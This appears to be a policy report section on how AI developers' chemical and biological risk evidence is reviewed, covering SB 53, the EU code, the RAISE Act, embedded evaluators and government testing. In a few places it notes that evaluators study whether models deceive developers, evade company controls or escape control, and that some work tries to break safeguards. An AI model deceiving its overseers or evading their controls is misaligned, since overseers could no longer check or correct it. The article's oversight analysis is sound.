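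The right number of reviewers depends on how quickly extra ones stop being useful. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer has a 20% chance of noticing a serious flaw in a study and a 1% chance of leaking the material, and that these chances are independent.

| Reviewers | Chance that at least one notices the flaw | Chance that at least one leaks the material |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
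| 5 | 67% | 5% |
| 20 | 99% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% |

Expanding the group from five to 20 greatly improves the chance of finding the flaw, but going to 100 barely improves it further and raises the risk of a leak. Real reviewers are not independent, however. If one organisation picks them all from the same field, they may miss the same things, and 20 of them may be little better than five.

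### What the law requires

Scientists can choose whether to use managed access, and the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers are also voluntary. Since 2025, lawmakers have begun to require some disclosure from AI developers.

California's SB 53 puts most of its duties on companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, including one in which a model gave expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. For each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. The law does not specify which tests developers must run.

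The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the binding EU AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models and names chemical and biological weapons among the risks that developers must assess. New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025, then amended it to follow California's law closely.

| | Start date | What the public gets | Permitted redactions | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
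|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | The framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each new model | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, and whatever other laws require | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025, with enforcement of the AI Act's duties from August 2026 | Summaries of the framework and model report, where these help to assess or reduce the risk | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
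| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | 72 hours |

The laws differ most in who can check a redaction. In California, a developer must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must keep the original for five years but does not have to send it to the state. An investigator could ask for the original later, but no official routinely compares the two versions.

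Companies that sign the EU code send their full model report to the European Commission's AI Office by the time they release the model. They may redact this version only if a national security law requires it. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials could use these samples to see how demanding a test was, which readers of the three public reports that Reed and colleagues graded could not do. This works only if the AI Office has staff who can tell a good virology test from a bad one. The code binds only companies that sign it. Meta declined to sign in 2025, though it still has to comply with the AI Act in some other way.

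California receives some information that the public does not see. Large developers send its Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

SB 53's duty to report incidents would probably not have covered Anthropic's five cases. It applies mainly to incidents that have already caused harm, or in which a model has deceived its developer or escaped the developer's control. A scientist who gets help with a worrying grant application and then loses their account fits none of these categories. Disclosure therefore remains largely the developer's choice for the kind of evidence that would be most useful for learning who is trying to misuse a model.

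### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have tested leading models for years, usually during a limited period of access before release. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company chose this approach because it cannot publish all its evidence, but evaluators can examine it and publish their conclusions.

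Anthropic began embedded assessments with METR in October. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The terms differ between the two companies and among OpenAI's own assessments.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
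| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Agreed models, data and records, and pre-approved employees | A handful of models, selected evaluations and records |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in set categories | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for any non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about them | That they happened, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

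Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it decides whether a passage belongs in one of the categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that an evaluator that objects to a redaction at OpenAI can appeal to the company's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The same committee will receive Transluce's complete report, so it will see anything OpenAI removes, but it is part of the organisation under review.

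Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will test at least one. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, but it will report which requests for more access OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats a similar right, to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, as essential to the agreement.

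Conversations with employees are another point of difference. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This rule prevents evaluators from publishing rumors as fact, but it weakens one of the main benefits of working on site. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". She also pointed out that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

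### Chemical and biological tests are mostly outside this work

The closest access has gone to evaluators who study loss of control. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* covers whether models behave as intended, whether they could evade a company's controls and how much they speed up AI research, but not chemical and biological misuse. OpenAI's first assessments likewise concern how models behave during training and internal use.

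SecureBio is the most likely exception, because it specialises in biology and Anthropic names it as an evaluator. However, Anthropic gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish. Its agreement with the consulting firm Accenture includes trying to break models' safeguards, which could extend to questions about weapons, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the work only in general terms.

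Earlier arrangements, which gave outside evaluators less access, did cover biology. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outsiders assess whether the model could help plan feasible laboratory work. An evaluator with more access could also ask, for example, whether the company ran biology tests that it left out of the model report, or how staff argued over an ambiguous result.

There may be a good reason to be slower here. An evaluator studying deception mostly handles trade secrets, but one studying biological misuse also handles material that could help an attacker, so every extra person with access adds some danger. That is a reason to choose evaluators carefully and give them secure equipment, but not to give them weaker rights to publish their overall conclusions.

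### What deep access has shown so far

Reviewers who see private material can catch problems in a developer's evidence, as METR's earlier work with Anthropic shows. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the support for it weak. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted that the risk was low partly because of its own tests, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

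A similar mistake could easily occur in a biological assessment, where a company might survey a handful of experts or test ten novices. Readers of a short public summary could not tell that someone had miscounted an answer.

In its next report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving considerably faster than before. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

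In late November the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White refused to provide the unredacted report, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

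Anthropic made these redactions to protect information that could speed up its competitors. Speeding them up may endanger the public as well as hurt Anthropic's business, but such information is very different from instructions for a weapon. A chemical or biological report could contain both kinds of secret, and readers can't tell from the redaction alone which kind was removed. A rule like California's, which makes developers justify each kind of redaction, at least helps readers tell them apart, though it would help more if an official could see the original.

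### Government testing

Government testers have access to classified knowledge that private evaluators lack. A tester who knows why a past weapons programme failed can check whether a model would have helped. Defence laboratories also have long experience with chemical weapons, the area where public tests are weakest.

The main testing bodies are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Both rely largely on developers' cooperation. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both bodies and several private evaluators. It gave outside testers early versions of o3 as well as release candidates. CAISI can also draw on a taskforce called TRAINS, which brings together experts from defence, energy, health and other agencies to test AI for national security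 risks.

The public sees little of the results. In 2024 the British institute reported that several leading models had answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctorates. It replaced the models' names with colours, so readers could not tell how any particular product had performed. Later that year the two institutes jointly published results for a named Claude model, including scores on LAB-Bench. The LAB-Bench questions were already public, which made it easier to name the model.

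Classified information further limits what testers can share. If they publish a question based on a classified file, or explain why a particular answer is alarming, they may reveal what is in the file. They may have to say only that a model raises concern. Even the developer may not get a full explanation if its staff lack security clearance, which makes the concern harder to address.

Government testing also has gaps. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that CAISI use the TRAINS taskforce to evaluate AI systems built specifically for biological design, including non-commercial ones. A university group that releases such a system may have no safety team and no agreement with an outside evaluator, so a government test could be the only independent one.

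### How much to take on trust

The best argument for restricted review is that full publication is not always sensible in this field. A few qualified reviewers can find most of the errors in a biological test without anyone publishing its answer key. They can also ask for missing evidence, which a reader of a published report cannot do. A developer also has a reason to do the work properly if it knows an expert will see how the work was done.

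Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues against relying on this too heavily. She writes about the danger of losing control of AI, where she thinks companies do not yet make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. Without settled methods, an evaluator's verdict is a matter of opinion, and other researchers cannot build on it if it stays private. Assessors of biological risk are somewhat better off, because they have benchmarks with human comparison scores and some controlled trials. But the final step of judging danger from test results is just as unsettled. That step usually contains the fewest hazardous details, so there is little reason to hide the reasoning.

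Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. METR and Transluce take no payment for this work, though OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing costs. Anthropic pays Accenture, and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Transluce also hopes to get broader access in 2027, and any organisation that wants more access has a reason to avoid annoying the company that grants it. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure more than changing who pays.

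Delays are harder to judge. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Wittmann and colleagues waited for the DNA companies' update before publishing, which shows why a delay can be right. But if the delay lasts until after a model's release, buyers and regulators lack the information when they most need it. Setting a fixed deadline for publication and sending the full finding to a government body at once would protect the public without letting the developer choose the date.

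There are no settled rules for any of this yet. At TechCrunch Disrupt in October, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that access alone does not make a result credible, and that evaluators also need suitable expertise and comparable methods. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
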